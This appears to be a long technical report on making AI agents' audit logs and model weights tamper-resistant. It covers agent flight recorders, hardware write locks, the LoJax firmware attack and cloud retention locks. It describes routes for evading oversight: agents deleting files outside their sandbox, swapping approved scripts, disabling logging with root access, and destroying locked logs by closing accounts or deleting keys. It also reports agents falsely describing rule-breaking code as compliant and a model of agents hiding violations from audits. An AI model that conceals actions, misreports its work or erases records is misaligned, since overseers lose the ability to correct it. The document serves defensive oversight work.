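Agent Flight Recorder intercepts an agent's tool calls, such as commands, file edits and database queries. For each call, it records the action the model proposed, the result of any policy check, who approved it, the command that actually ran, and what changed. It also records the documents the agent consulted, the software versions in use, and any other agent that delegated the task. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning, partly because it varies between providers and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. The recorder can encrypt each entry with a separate key, so an operator can show an auditor three entries out of a thousand and keep the rest private.

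Beshane's RuntimeGuard-AI V2 is narrower in scope. It records a policy program's decisions about whether to allow a request, and stores hashes of the request in place of the prompt. The caller gets a signed receipt showing whether the record has reached the disk. Beshane rebuilt the system because the released prototype of an earlier version did not reproduce its published performance figures, and the claims in the new paper are unusually careful.

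*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* puts a policy gate and an executor between the agent and the operating system. A ledger records the gate's decision, the execution, a receipt and the closing of each case. The ledger is protected mainly by being stored outside the area where the agent may write, so it is only as safe as the sandbox (the operating-system barrier around the agent). In one of 66 test attacks, the agent silently deleted a decoy file outside its workspace because the file was on a different drive. A ledger on such a drive could be exposed in the same way.

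Halo-record, an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan, runs inside the agent. It logs tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals in a hash chain, storing hashes and redacted summaries instead of the raw values. PunkGo routes actions through a separate program, which runs on the user's computer and records them in a Merkle tree.

| Recorder | What has to be trustworthy | Measured cost |
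|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | The recorder and its machine until a break-in, then the roots on the blockchain | Median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, plus a projected $2.30 in blockchain fees per 100,000 events |
| RuntimeGuard-AI V2 | The program, its policy file, its signing keys and the machine's storage | Median of 142 microseconds per request without waiting for the disk, 16 milliseconds with waiting |
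| Ledger in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* | The gate, the executor and the sandbox | About 4.5 times the original write time after a fix for lost records |
| Halo-record | The agent's own process, and an outside witness if there is one | None reported |
| PunkGo | The recording program and the machine's administrator | Median below 1.3 milliseconds per action, about 400 actions per second |

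These figures are hard to compare, because the recorders do different work and were tested on different workloads. Ordinary text logging of the events used to test Agent Flight Recorder took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the recorder adds little overhead. Most of those events were synthetic, but Bindschaedler and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replayed 38 events from a real coding agent. The $2.30 is a projection from a test network, and assumes the roots are written to a cheap secondary network built on the Ethereum blockchain. Writing them directly to Ethereum would cost $6,885.

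PunkGo relies on the administrator, which is a serious limit for a log on a personal computer. Zhang acknowledges that someone with root access can stop the program, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. PunkGo is meant to resist tampering by agents without root access.

### Actions missing from the log

A log with valid hashes can still be missing an important entry, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. If an agent reaches a database by a route that bypasses the recorder, the log will have no entry for that access. Linking the roots of successive batches exposes a missing batch, but not an event that somebody suppressed before the recorder closed its batch.

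RuntimeGuard-AI V2 has stronger defences for requests that do pass through it. It numbers its records and rejects a log with a gap in the numbers. If a write fails, it stops instead of continuing without a record. A caller who holds a signed receipt for a decision can also demand that the operator produce the matching record. But an agent's developer does not have to send every request through the program, and whoever controls the signing key can drop records before signing the batch. The omission might then be detectable only if the caller had kept the receipt.

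In halo-record, an operator could delete a day's records and recompute the rest of the chain. A witness that had stored the number of entries and the latest hash that evening would expose the deletion. The witness would not help if the operator had switched the recorder off that morning, because later events would never have been recorded.

Records can also disappear without any attack. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports that no records were lost when the tests ran one at a time, but 9.66% were lost when two processes wrote at once, and 31.32% with eight. Some lines were also garbled, and the program that read the ledger skipped malformed lines without a warning. A lock that admits one writer at a time, together with a forced write to disk, reduced the loss to zero. Many operators run several agents that write to one text file, and they should probably test for these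 problems before worrying about cryptography.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) uses other people's records to find actions missing from an agent's log. It treats the agent and the team that runs it as one audited party, which may leave actions out of its own log. To show that an agent sent no forbidden email, an auditor needs evidence from an independent system, such as a mail gateway that another team runs. If the gateway lists 41 messages and the agent's log lists 40, the log is missing one. This is the most convincing way to detect omissions, but it works only for actions that have to pass through somebody else's system. An agent that alters a file on its own machine may leave no second record.

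### False entries

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* also assumes that the audited party never records an action it did not take, but real agents sometimes do. After the July 2026 attack on the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, investigators found spoofed tool calls in about 7% of the agents' transcripts, according to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026). In that study's own experiments, agents could not tamper with their logs, but 22% of their reports described rule-breaking code as compliant.

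A recorder can reduce the problem by capturing the action itself. Agent Flight Recorder stores the command as sent to the tool and the tool's result, instead of the agent's account of them. Its record of human approval is weaker because it may be only a name in a text field. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signature that ties the approver to the specific action.

RuntimeGuard-AI V2 does not check the model, user or time that callers supply. If a caller names the wrong model, the program signs a record with the wrong name. Beshane stresses that a signature shows that a trusted key signed a statement, but doesn't prove that any model ran. Halo-record can import entries from other logging tools, and a false imported entry gets a valid hash like any other.

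An entry may also record an approval accurately but mislead readers about what ran. In an early version of the separation-of-duties system, the gate approved a description of an action, and the agent could swap the script before it ran. Two of seven such swaps deleted a test file. Once the approval included a hash of the exact file, none of the seven swapped scripts ran. Another flaw let an agent use the same approval twice. The ledger entry looked normal, and only a test that deliberately replayed an old approval revealed the flaw.

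### The delay before a record is durable

A crash can erase a log line that is still in memory, even though the action it describes has already happened. Beshane argues that with any logging method, a program must either answer the caller immediately and risk losing the record, or make the caller wait until the record is written to disk.

Beshane measured both options with four parallel workers on an Apple M4 Pro. Without waiting for disk writes, the program handled about 27,000 requests per second, with a median delay of 142 microseconds. With a forced disk write for every record, it handled about 240 per second, and the median delay rose to 16 milliseconds. Adding workers did not increase throughput, because the program writes records one at a time to keep them in order. The delay rose from about 4 milliseconds with one worker to 32 with eight, while the total stayed near 243 requests per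 second.

This adds little delay for a single agent, since a language model often takes seconds to choose its next action. A shared service that logs for thousands of agents could reach the limit of 243 per second and would then need several logs.

Agent Flight Recorder's 48 microseconds are probably too short to include a forced disk write, so a crash could erase its newest entries. Each entry also includes the action's effects, so the recorder can complete it only after the action. If a crash happens in between, a database could be deleted with no record of who deleted it.

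An outsider must wait still longer before relying on the entry. At one event per second and 100 events per batch, an entry may wait 100 seconds until the recorder sends the root to the blockchain. During that time an intruder can rewrite the entry and all the hashes that depend on it. Batches of ten shorten the wait to ten seconds but raise the projected fees from $2.30 to $22.95 per 100,000 events. An operator can also delay the roots on purpose, and somebody outside would have to notice the delay. Halo-record leaves a similar interval, whose length depends on how often its witness stores its values.

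The separation-of-duties ledger now forces each write to disk, which accounts for much of its higher write time. The same study found that a growing ledger can also slow the agent, because the gate has to look up earlier approvals. At 50,000 lines, finding the newest record took 164 milliseconds. Reading the file backwards cut this to less than one millisecond, but finding the oldest record still took 228 milliseconds.

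### When more audits lead to more concealment

In an October 2026 working paper, the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden asked how an agent would respond to audits if it could hide what it had done (summarised in Nordqvist, 2026, *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*). In their model, a provider sets the agent's objective and decides when to inspect its actions. The agent can take an authorised or an unauthorised path, and it can work to make an unauthorised action harder to detect. More inspection deters some agents from breaking the rules, but gives the others a stronger reason to hide what they did.

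Suppose an agent gains 10 points from an unauthorised action and loses 100 if an audit finds evidence of it. The agent loses 2 points by hiding the evidence, which cuts the chance that an audit finds it from 100% to 10%.

- If the provider audits 1% of actions, the expected penalty without hiding is 1 point. Hiding isn't worth 2 points, so the agent breaks the rule openly and gains 9.
- At 20%, the expected penalty without hiding is 20 points, which would deter the agent. With hiding it is only 2, plus 2 for the effort, so the agent breaks the rule, hides the evidence and gains 6.
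- At 90%, even the hidden action has an expected cost of 11 points, and the agent follows the rule.

Raising the audit rate from 1% to 20% therefore leads the agent to start hiding evidence. An auditor might also find fewer violations than before and wrongly conclude that the agent had improved. If hiding removed all the evidence, the agent would gain 8 points at every audit rate, whatever the penalty.

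Gans and Holden identify conditions under which infrequent random audits deter every type of agent in their model. Evidence of the violation must survive attempts to conceal it, the agent must not learn before it acts which actions the provider will audit, and the provider must be able to build a strong enough penalty into the agent's objective. In the example, a 1% audit rate with a penalty of 2,000 points would be enough if hiding were impossible.

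A log outside the agent's reach can help meet the condition about evidence, but only for logged actions. Gans and Holden also discuss reducing what the agent gains from a violation and giving it credit for stopping or for disclosing a problem. If an agent can't solve a task and gets credit only for completing it, an unauthorised attempt may leave it no worse off than giving up.

The paper is theoretical, and Gans and Holden did not test their proposals in a company's systems or measure how often deployed agents hide evidence. Their result assumes that an agent weighs gains against penalties and knows roughly how likely an audit is, which may not be true of a trained model.

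## Write locks in chips and drives since the 2000s

A hash chain and an outside witness can reveal that an administrator rewrote a log, but they can't prevent it. Many chips and drives have a write lock that can. The device itself checks the lock on every write command, so root privileges on the computer may not be enough to bypass it. These locks differ mainly in what it takes to remove them. Some require a screwdriver, others require a restart or a secret key, and a few are permanent.

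### Protect pins and the SD card switch

A computer's start-up firmware usually sits in a small flash chip on the main board. Chromebooks protect this chip using a write-protect pin and a status register, a few bits that hold the chip's settings. Some of those bits mark the read-only addresses, and another lets the pin lock the register. While that bit is set and the pin carries the protect signal, the chip ignores any command to change the register, so somebody has to change the voltage on the pin to lift the lock.

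The pin locks only the register, whose bits protect the data. If a manufacturer wires the pin correctly but never sets those bits, every write to the data still succeeds. On many chips, the pin provides no protection in the fastest transfer mode because it serves as a data line.

At least one manufacturer has put a write-protect pin on a whole solid-state drive. Buloz (2022), in *NVMe write protection support*, described a module made for the industrial computer company Kontron. While the pin is high, nobody can change the user's data. An attempted write produced a "critical medium error", as if the disk were failing, and Buloz asked Linux developers whether the manufacturer had chosen the right error code. Such a pin can cut off the circuit that writes to the flash memory, or the drive's firmware can read the pin and reject writes. In the second case, a firmware bug could undo the protection.

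The sliding switch on an SD card is not connected to the card's electronics. A contact in the card reader senses the switch's position, and the computer's software should avoid writing when the switch is set to locked. A reader without the contact, or a program that ignores it, can still write to the card. The switch is therefore policy-enforced, even though it is a physical part. SD cards also have write-protect bits in an internal register, which the card's own controller enforces.

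### Registers that stay locked until a reset

Other locks use a bit in a register instead of a pin. Once software sets the bit, no software can clear it until the chip resets or loses power. The start-up firmware can lock its own memory this way before it starts the operating system, so the memory is already locked if malware arrives later.

Anyone who can restart the machine, including most administrators, can briefly lift this kind of lock. This matters little if the first program to run after every restart sets the lock again. If an update leaves out that step, the memory stays writable, and the owner is unlikely to notice because the computer otherwise works normally.

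### One-time fuses

A fuse in a chip is a tiny element that a strong current permanently changes. Each fuse stores one bit, and programming turns it from 0 to 1. Nobody can reverse this, including the manufacturer. An attacker may still be able to program the fuses that remain at 0, for example changing 0101 to 0111, so chips often have another fuse that blocks further programming of the group.

A processor typically has some thousands of fuse bits, far too few to hold a model, since a 14 GB weight file has 112 billion bits. Manufacturers often use 256 of the fuse bits to store the hash of a public key, and the processor then runs only firmware signed with the matching private key. If someone steals the private key, the owner can't replace the hash unless the chip's designers included spare fuses. The same space could hold the SHA-256 hash of one set of weights, but the device could then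 never accept another model.

### Memory that accepts only authenticated writes

Phones and some solid-state drives have a small storage area called the replay protected memory block (RPMB), which only the holder of a secret key can change. The owner programs the key into the device once. The Arch Linux manual for *nvme-rpmb*, a Linux command that manages this area, warns that nobody can undo this step.

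Each write request contains the data, the current value of a counter, and a MAC computed from both using the key. The device recomputes the MAC and compares the counter with its own. If both match, it stores the data and adds one to its counter.

Suppose the counter is at 41, and an attacker records a valid request that sets the oldest permitted model version to 6. The owner later raises the oldest permitted version to 7, which brings the counter to 43. If the attacker resends the recorded request to permit version 6 again, the MAC is still correct, but the device rejects the request because it contains 41 instead of 43. The attacker can't correct the counter in the request, because changing it would require a new MAC.

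Anyone who holds an RPMB's key can write to it at any time, so the protection depends on keeping the key secret. An intruder with root access can read a key stored in a file on the same computer. Phones usually keep the key in a part of the processor that the main operating system can't read. If nobody has programmed a key yet, that intruder may be able to program one, and the owner can't replace it. An RPMB usually holds megabytes at most, so in an AI system it suits a hash or a version number better than the weights.

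### Write protection on NVMe drives

NVM Express (2024), the specification that most solid-state drives in servers follow, defines four write-protection states. They apply to a namespace, a section of a drive that the computer treats as a separate disk.

| State | How it ends |
|---|---|
| No Write Protect | A command from the computer starts one of the other states |
| Write Protect | A command from the computer lifts it |
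| Write Protect Until Power Cycle | The drive loses power and starts again |
| Permanent Write Protect | Never |

The ordinary Write Protect state survives a power cut, but an administrator can lift it with one command, so it protects more against accidents than intruders. The two stronger states are optional even on drives that support write protection, so buyers have to check for them. Resetting the drive's controller without cutting the power does not lift either one.

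A setting in the RPMB area controls whether the drive accepts commands to enter the two stronger states. Without this setting, an intruder could permanently lock a company's drives.

When a namespace is protected, the drive must reject ordinary writes to it and the Format and Sanitize commands, which erase data in bulk. The drive must also reject any command addressed to another namespace that would change the protected one. Reads still work, as does the Namespace Attachment command, which connects a namespace to a controller or disconnects it. An administrator can therefore make the protected data inaccessible to the computer without altering it.

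The drive's firmware normally enforces these rules. They cover commands that would modify protected data, which a firmware update does not in itself do. Altered firmware could allow writes despite the lock, so an owner also depends on how well the manufacturer prevents unauthorised updates.

### How attackers got around the locks on PC firmware

PC firmware is a good test of write locks because malware in the flash chip runs before the operating system and survives a new hard disk. In 2011 NIST published SP 800-147, guidelines for protecting a PC's start-up firmware. It recommended signed updates and hardware write protection that no program could bypass.

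ESET's *LoJax* (2018) describes two bits that Intel's chipsets used to control writes to flash memory. One bit enabled writing, and the second, the lock bit, was meant to keep the first at zero. When software set the first bit, the chipset allowed the change and then interrupted the processor so that a firmware routine could set the bit back. If the firmware's developers had left out that routine, the memory stayed writable.

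In 2014 security researchers found that another program could write to the memory even when the routine that closes it works correctly. The memory is open briefly before the routine closes it, and on a multi-core processor another program can write to it in that time. Trend Micro's *LoJax UEFI Rootkit Used in Cyberespionage* identifies the flaw as CVE-2014-8273.

Intel already had a better lock by then. Its chipsets from about 2008 onwards have a third bit, which allows writes only while every core is running in a special mode reserved for firmware, so an attacker's program has no core to run on while writes are allowed. But the firmware has to switch this bit on, and a machine whose firmware omits that step doesn't get this protection.

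ESET, a Slovak security company, reported in September 2018 that attackers had used these weaknesses. A hacking group known as Sednit, APT28 or Fancy Bear had targeted government bodies in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe. In at least one case, it had put a malicious module into a computer's flash chip. The module installed a program on the Windows disk during start-up, so the infection survived reinstalling Windows or replacing the disk. ESET believed this was the first such implant found on a victim's machine.

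The group's installation tool checked the three bits. If the memory was already writable, or nothing prevented the tool from making it writable, the tool wrote the altered firmware immediately. If only the older lock was active, it used the flaw from 2014. If the newer lock was active, it stopped. ESET concluded that the victim had either badly configured firmware or a chipset from before about 2008, and that the tool would have failed on a properly configured modern machine. The tool also searched for a firmware component with known flaws but did nothing with the result, which suggests that the group wanted to get further.

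A chip's write lock protects a machine only if the firmware has set the right bits by the time other programs run. An owner can check those bits with a tool such as CHIPSEC, which is free and tests firmware security. Permanent write protection on a drive, or a protect pin on a flash chip, also works only if someone has enabled it. A data sheet or supplier's statement that a product "supports" a write lock is little evidence that anyone has switched it on.

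Secure Boot, the PC feature that checks signatures on the program that starts the operating system, wouldn't have prevented the attack because it treats the contents of the flash chip as trustworthy. Intel's Boot Guard, available since 2013, uses hardware to check the firmware itself. According to ESET, a correctly configured machine with Boot Guard would not have started after the attack.

That would have stopped the malware but left the owner without a working computer. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, published as SP 800-193 a few months before ESET's report, therefore recommend that a device also be able to restore good firmware after an attack. They extend the earlier advice to other parts of a computer, such as drives and network cards. ESET advised owners of infected machines to rewrite the flash chip or, failing that, replace the main board.

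### What "hardware WORM" means

Makers of archive storage often advertise "hardware WORM" as an alternative to the retention locks of cloud storage. FAST LTA, a German company that sells an archive system called Silent Cubes, argues for it in *Why Software WORM Is Not the Same as Hardware WORM* (2026). The company points out that a software lock sits on top of ordinary storage, so whoever controls the infrastructure can reformat the disks or delete the whole account, and then delete the logs. It describes hardware WORM as a lock that no stolen password or root access can remove.

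FAST LTA has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its criticism of software locks is mostly fair. Its description of its own lock is harder to follow, because *Immutable Storage* (2026) defines hardware WORM as independent of the operating system, firmware, drivers and user privileges, then says in the next sentence that Silent Cubes enforce it "at firmware level".

On its WORM storage page, FAST LTA says the lock is in the hardware controller and claims that no firmware update can alter a stored record. It also says customers can delete a record once its retention period has expired. The device must therefore check the date against a clock and allow a deletion it previously blocked. A fixed circuit could in principle do this, but designers would usually use firmware.

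The statements may be consistent if "firmware" has two meanings. The lock could be independent of the firmware in the customer's computers and still be part of the firmware in the archive's own controller. Silent Cubes' retention lock would then stop a customer's administrator, but not necessarily the manufacturer or an attacker who could install altered controller firmware. Such a lock would probably satisfy the SEC's 2003 interpretation, but probably not NIST's stricter control, which requires hardware-enforced, write-once media.

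An independent laboratory could settle the question with a few experiments on a test unit:

- Remove a disk, connect it to an ordinary computer and try to overwrite a record.
- Move the device's clock forward by ten years and request a deletion.
- Try the service functions, such as a factory reset.
- With the manufacturer's help, install controller firmware without the retention check, and request a deletion again.

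The last experiment would be the most informative. If the deletion succeeds, firmware enforced the lock, and its strength depends on who can sign an update. If the device still blocks the deletion, that supports the claim that the lock is independent of firmware. FAST LTA also says that customers can verify the integrity of their data at any time. These checks are useful, but they show only that nobody has changed a record so far, not that nobody can.

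### Storage that protects data from its own computer

Ordinary drives carry out any valid command from the computer they are attached to. Researchers have been working on drives that protect data from that computer since at least 2000, when John Strunk and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published *Self-Securing Storage*. Their prototype logged every request and kept the old versions of all data for a set period, and the attached computer could not override this. An intruder with root access could overwrite a file, but the administrator could recover the earlier version through a separate, protected interface. The researchers estimated that disks of the time could hold several weeks of old versions. An intruder could stay hidden until the old versions expired, or try to use up the space for them by filling the disk with junk data.

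Radu Sion's *Strong WORM* (2008) addressed a different threat, an owner who has physical access to the storage and later regrets storing a record. A tamper-resistant processor beside the disks signed each record when it arrived, and signed a separate proof when the system deleted an expired record. The disks remained rewritable, so the owner could destroy a record early but couldn't produce the proof that it had expired. Despite the name, the storage was tamper-evident rather than write-once.

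In *HARDLOG*, Ahmad, Lee and Peinado (2022) proposed a separate device for logs. They considered commercial write-once drives poorly suited to this job because someone has to replace full drives by hand, and an administrator can read the logs remotely only through the monitored computer's operating system. An intruder may control that system, and the administrator gets no proof that the data came from the drive.

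The HardLog prototype is a small circuit board with ordinary storage that connects by USB to the computer it monitors. It keeps an index of where the next entry goes, which only moves forward, so the computer can add entries but can't overwrite old ones. Only the administrator can reset the index and free the space, using a secret key over an encrypted connection. That connection runs through the monitored computer, so an intruder can cut it off but can't forge the administrator's commands.

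When its storage is nearly full, the device stops accepting entries and signals the computer to pause any program that would generate more. Ahmad and colleagues expect a company computer to produce up to a gigabyte of logs a day, so 64 GB would last about two months. The device also needs a capacitor that can power it for about a second, because an intruder might cut the power to destroy entries still in its memory.

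Speed was the main difficulty. Sending one 512-byte message to a drive over USB takes about 90 microseconds, which allows roughly 12,000 messages per second, while a busy computer can produce hundreds of thousands of log entries per second. HardLog therefore makes the computer wait only before riskier events. Before it starts a program or changes a user's privileges, the device must have received all the entries so far. The computer can read a file or send network data without waiting, and it forwards those entries shortly afterwards.

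The longest possible delay for such an entry is

d = 2t + c

where t is the time needed to send a full buffer and receive confirmation, and c is the time needed to free up other resources. The factor of 2 covers an entry that arrives just after a transfer has begun, and has to wait for that transfer and then for its own. With t at 7 milliseconds and c at 1, for example, the delay could reach 15 milliseconds. The prototype kept to a limit of 15 milliseconds in stress tests, and slowed a range of ordinary programs by an average of 6.3%.

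Ahmad and colleagues considered this fast enough because the best published attack on logs needed hundreds of milliseconds. A year later, *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) showed that a simple attack could load its code and overwrite a chosen memory address in about 5 milliseconds. All three HardLog researchers worked on the later paper, so they were correcting their own estimate.

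The same study found a second weakness in existing audit systems, which is that their logging rules miss most of an attack. Gandhi and colleagues compared seven sets of rules with 164 published attacks on operating systems. Even the best set covered, on average, only 15.4% of the system calls (requests from a program to the operating system) in an attack. Even a perfectly protected log is of little use to an investigator if it leaves out most of what the attacker did.

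OmniLog logs every system call and protects each entry before the call goes ahead. To save time, it first stores entries in a part of main memory that the processor stops the operating system from accessing, and copies them to a protected drive later. The average slowdown was 3.2% on an Arm computer and 3.6% on an x86 computer. OmniLog needs no external device, but it relies on more trusted software inside the monitored computer, and a flaw in that software could expose the log. Microsoft's public code repository for *HardLog*, the earlier prototype, has been read-only since August 1, 2025.

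HardLog and OmniLog both assume that the operating system is trustworthy until an attacker takes it over. They protect entries made before that moment and treat later ones as worthless. This works well against an AI agent that starts with few privileges and breaks out, since the log would show how it did so. It works much less well against an agent with root access, which could switch off the logging program as one of its first actions, leaving the device to preserve a log that ends there.

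### Serving a model from a locked drive

The Write Protect Until Power Cycle state could protect a model's weights while the model is in service. An operator with a 14 GB weight file would give it a namespace of its own, because everything else on the server, including logs and temporary files, still has to be writable. The operator then

1. copies the file to the namespace;
2. locks the namespace until the next power cycle;
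3. reads the file back and compares its hash with a reference value stored elsewhere;
4. starts the serving program, which loads the weights.

The operator locks the drive before checking the file because somebody could otherwise alter the file between the check and the lock. The drive starts up unlocked after a power cut, so the operator has to repeat steps 2 and 3 before putting the model back into service.

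From then on, an intruder or an AI agent with root access can't edit the stored file, delete it or format the namespace. This is much stronger protection than Linux's immutable flag provides. Installing a new model requires a power cycle, which can help the operator because an unplanned one is easy to notice. Permanent Write Protect would make relocking the drive unnecessary, but the space used by each new version of the model could never be reused.

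An "until power cycle" lock is only as secure as the control over the drive's power. Many servers have a separate management controller that lets an administrator turn the machine off and on remotely, and some allow software to cut power to a single drive slot. NVM Express also describes a power-saving mode that removes main power from an idle drive's controller. Operators should test whether any of these lifts the lock on their drives, and restrict access to those that do.

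The drive's write lock doesn't cover the copy of the weights in the GPU's memory, which is the copy used to produce answers. If someone alters that copy, restarting the serving program from the locked drive would at least restore the correct weights.

The lock also does not prevent substitution. An administrator can disconnect the locked namespace and attach another that holds a different model. A technician can replace the drive with another of the same type, and the server will load whatever it contains. To catch a substitution, the program that loads the weights has to check their hash each time. The server could store the expected hash in its RPMB area, protected by a key that neither the administrator nor the technician holds.

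## Cloud locks, permissions and instructions since 2018

An organisation that rents cloud storage can't set a write lock on the drives, because the provider owns them and may keep other customers' data on them. It can instead use a retention lock, which the provider's storage software enforces. Amazon introduced one for its S3 storage service in November 2018, and Microsoft and Google introduced similar locks that year. All three companies offer the locks partly for brokers that have to comply with Rule 17a-4, but the locks work the same way for weight files and AI logs.

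Permissions, file flags and written instructions are cheaper but much weaker. People still rely on them heavily, including to restrict AI agents with access to production systems.

### Amazon's governance and compliance modes

Amazon Web Services (AWS) stores each file in S3, its cloud storage service, as an object in a bucket. S3's retention lock, Object Lock, works only in buckets with versioning, where S3 keeps the old file when a new one is uploaded under the same name. Each upload becomes a version with its own ID, and a lock applies to a single version. According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, every lock with an end date is in one of two modes.

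In governance mode, most users can't delete a locked version before its retention date. A user with a special permission can, but has to add a line to the request stating that it should bypass the lock. This requirement helps protect against a script that deletes more than it should. It offers little protection in AWS's web console, which adds the line automatically, so an administrator with the permission who clicks "delete" there will delete the version. AWS's *Object Lock considerations* explains that the same permission also lets its holder shorten or remove the retention period.

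In compliance mode, no user can delete the version early, not even the root user, who otherwise has full control of the account. Nobody can change the mode or shorten the retention period, although anyone with permission to set retention dates can extend it. The maximum period is 100 years, so mistyping 2027 as 2107 would lock a file for 80 extra years, and the customer would keep paying to store it. To guard against such mistakes, customers can test their settings in governance mode first and set a rule on the bucket that rejects periods above a chosen limit.

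A legal hold is a lock with no expiry date. It suits an investigation in which an engineer wants to preserve a model's weights and logs but doesn't know for how long. The permission to bypass governance mode has no effect on a legal hold. But anyone with permission to place holds can also remove them, so a hold offers little protection against an administrator who has both permissions.

S3 can also start the retention period at an event such as a model's retirement, which suits weights because nobody knows at deployment when that will be. Suppose an operator sets a one-year period and an "event hold" that lasts while the model is in service. On January 1, 2027, the earliest deletion date is January 1, 2028, and it moves forward every day. If the operator retires the model and releases the hold on June 1, 2028, the date stops at June 1, 2029. Cutting the period to one day and then releasing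 the hold would not allow earlier deletion, because S3 never replaces the date it has already calculated with an earlier one.

Since November 2023, AWS has let customers enable Object Lock on existing buckets as well as new ones. Enabling it doesn't lock any objects by itself. Someone still has to give each object a retention period or set a default for the bucket. An auditor who hears that a bucket "has Object Lock" should ask for a list of the objects with their modes and retention dates. S3 can produce this list, but AWS warns that it may be up to 48 hours out of date.

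### The locks at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's Azure cloud calls its retention locks time-based retention policies. Each policy starts unlocked so that the customer can test it, and Microsoft recommends locking it, typically within 24 hours. Once a policy is locked, nobody can delete it or shorten its retention period.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether unlocked immutability policies protect files against deletion. Its overview of immutable storage says they do, while *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data* says they don't. The difference hardly matters if the threat is an administrator, who can delete an unlocked policy.

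Google offers two kinds of lock. Bucket Lock applies one retention period to everything in a bucket, including files already there. With a one-year period, Google Cloud blocks the deletion of a month-old file for another 11 months but allows the deletion of a two-year-old file immediately. Object Retention Lock sets a date for each file separately. It has an Unlocked and a Locked mode, which are named GOVERNANCE and COMPLIANCE in one of Google's programming interfaces, as at Amazon. Authorised users can remove either kind of protection until somebody locks it.

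| | Amazon S3 | Azure Blob Storage | Google Cloud Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting that a privileged user can remove | Governance mode | Unlocked policy | Unlocked policy or mode |
| Setting that no user can weaken | Compliance mode | Locked policy | Locked policy or mode |
| Longest period | 100 years | 400 years | 100 years |
| Uploading a file under a locked file's name | Creates a new version | Fails under a container-level policy, creates a new version under a version-level policy | Fails without versioning, replaces the current version with it |
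| Deleting the account or project | Possible, and AWS deletes the files after 90 days | Fails for a storage account that still contains protected files | Possible after somebody removes a block on deletion |

Google lets users edit some of a locked file's metadata (the labels attached to it), while Azure rejects such edits. If a team stores a weight file's expected hash in an editable label, somebody could change it to the hash of another file and then make the server load that file, even though the original file is locked.

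When an Azure customer's main region fails and they switch to a copy of their data in a second region, any policy changes made since the last synchronisation are missing there. An operator who locked a policy an hour before the failure may have to lock it again.

Cohasset Associates, a records management consultancy, has assessed Amazon's and Microsoft's locks against the SEC's rule. Microsoft hired the firm to assess its lock. Such a report is reasonable evidence that the strict setting works as described, but Microsoft says a policy must be locked to comply with the rule.

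### Locking a log that is still growing

A retention lock suits a finished file, but a log keeps growing until the system stops. For logs, Azure has the append blob, a type of file to which programs can only add blocks at the end. A customer can allow these additions under a locked policy while the existing blocks stay protected. Once the policy is locked, nobody can change this setting.

The retention period of an append blob runs from the last addition. In Microsoft's example, a log with a 90-day policy receives new entries for ten days and so stays locked for 100 days from its creation. A log that receives an entry every day would never reach the end of its retention period. An operator that must erase personal data by a deadline should therefore start a new file each day or week.

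With S3, an operator would usually collect log lines on the machine and upload them as a series of finished files. Frequent uploads are safer, because anyone who controls the machine can change a line until it is uploaded. S3 can also record who accessed the files in a bucket, but it can't deliver these records directly to a bucket with Object Lock. The operator has to collect them in an ordinary bucket and then copy them to the locked one.

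An investigator may also want to know who changed the lock settings. AWS can record such changes in CloudTrail, its log of the requests made in an account. Azure keeps a log with each container-level policy for as long as the policy exists, listing up to seven commands and the user who ran each one. According to Microsoft, Azure doesn't audit changes to version-level policies or holds. Azure customers who want both separate versions and a record of who set the locks therefore have to give up one or build the record themselves.

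### Ways around compliance mode

In S3's compliance mode, a customer can delete a locked file early only by closing the whole AWS account, which doesn't have to be emptied first. The owner can reopen the account through AWS support within 90 days, provided it pays any outstanding bill within 30 days of the closure. After 90 days, AWS deletes the content. Someone who controls the account can therefore have an archive with a seven-year lock deleted after 90 days, unless somebody else notices the closure in time to reopen the account.

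Whether an AI agent can close an account depends on how the company has organised its accounts. A standalone account can be closed only through the web console, so an agent with only access keys can't close it. Larger companies usually group their accounts under a management account, from which they can close most of the others with a typed command. An agent with sufficient rights in the management account could close the account that holds the archive.

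An operator can reduce this risk by keeping a second copy in an account with different administrators. S3 can automatically copy locked objects to another bucket, together with their retention settings. If CloudTrail delivers its log to a bucket in the same account, AWS deletes the log when the account closes, including the record of what the administrator who closed it did beforehand. The same management account shouldn't control both accounts, because it could close them both.

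When a customer locks a bucket's policy, Google Cloud automatically places a lien on the project that contains the bucket, which blocks the project's deletion. But the project's owner can remove the lien. For locks on individual files, Google promises to place the lien only "at best effort", so an administrator should check that it is there. Azure is stricter, since customers can't delete a storage account while it contains protected files. Microsoft's contracts determine what happens to locked data if the customer stops paying.

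#### Deleting the key

A customer can lose a locked file faster by deleting its encryption key than by closing the account. S3 encrypts all new objects, and many customers control the key themselves through AWS's Key Management Service. If they delete the key, Object Lock still protects the file, but nobody can read it. AWS warns that deletion is normally irreversible. The only delay is a waiting period, which AWS (2015) set at 7 to 30 days when it introduced key deletion. The customer can cancel the deletion during that period.

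An administrator who controls the key could therefore crypto-shred the organisation's own records, making a log with a seven-year lock unreadable within a week. For weights, the damage is limited if another copy exists, but an audit record often has no other copy. Google prevents this for keys in its own key service, where customers can't destroy a key version that encrypts a locked file until the file's retention period ends. An AWS customer can get part of this protection by giving control of the key to people who have no rights over the bucket, and alerting somebody else when the key is scheduled for deletion.

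#### Waiting for the date

Once a retention lock expires, anyone with ordinary permission to delete can remove the file. Many companies also set rules that delete old files automatically to save money. S3 does not apply these rules while the lock lasts, but they can take effect soon after it expires. An intruder who stays hidden for 40 days will outlast a 30-day lock on the log of the break-in without attacking the lock.

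The retention period should therefore depend on how long misconduct might go unnoticed rather than on the cost of storage. The cloud provider's software compares the date with the provider's clock, so the customer can't shorten the period by moving a clock forward, which is a concern with an archive device in the customer's own building.

#### The provider

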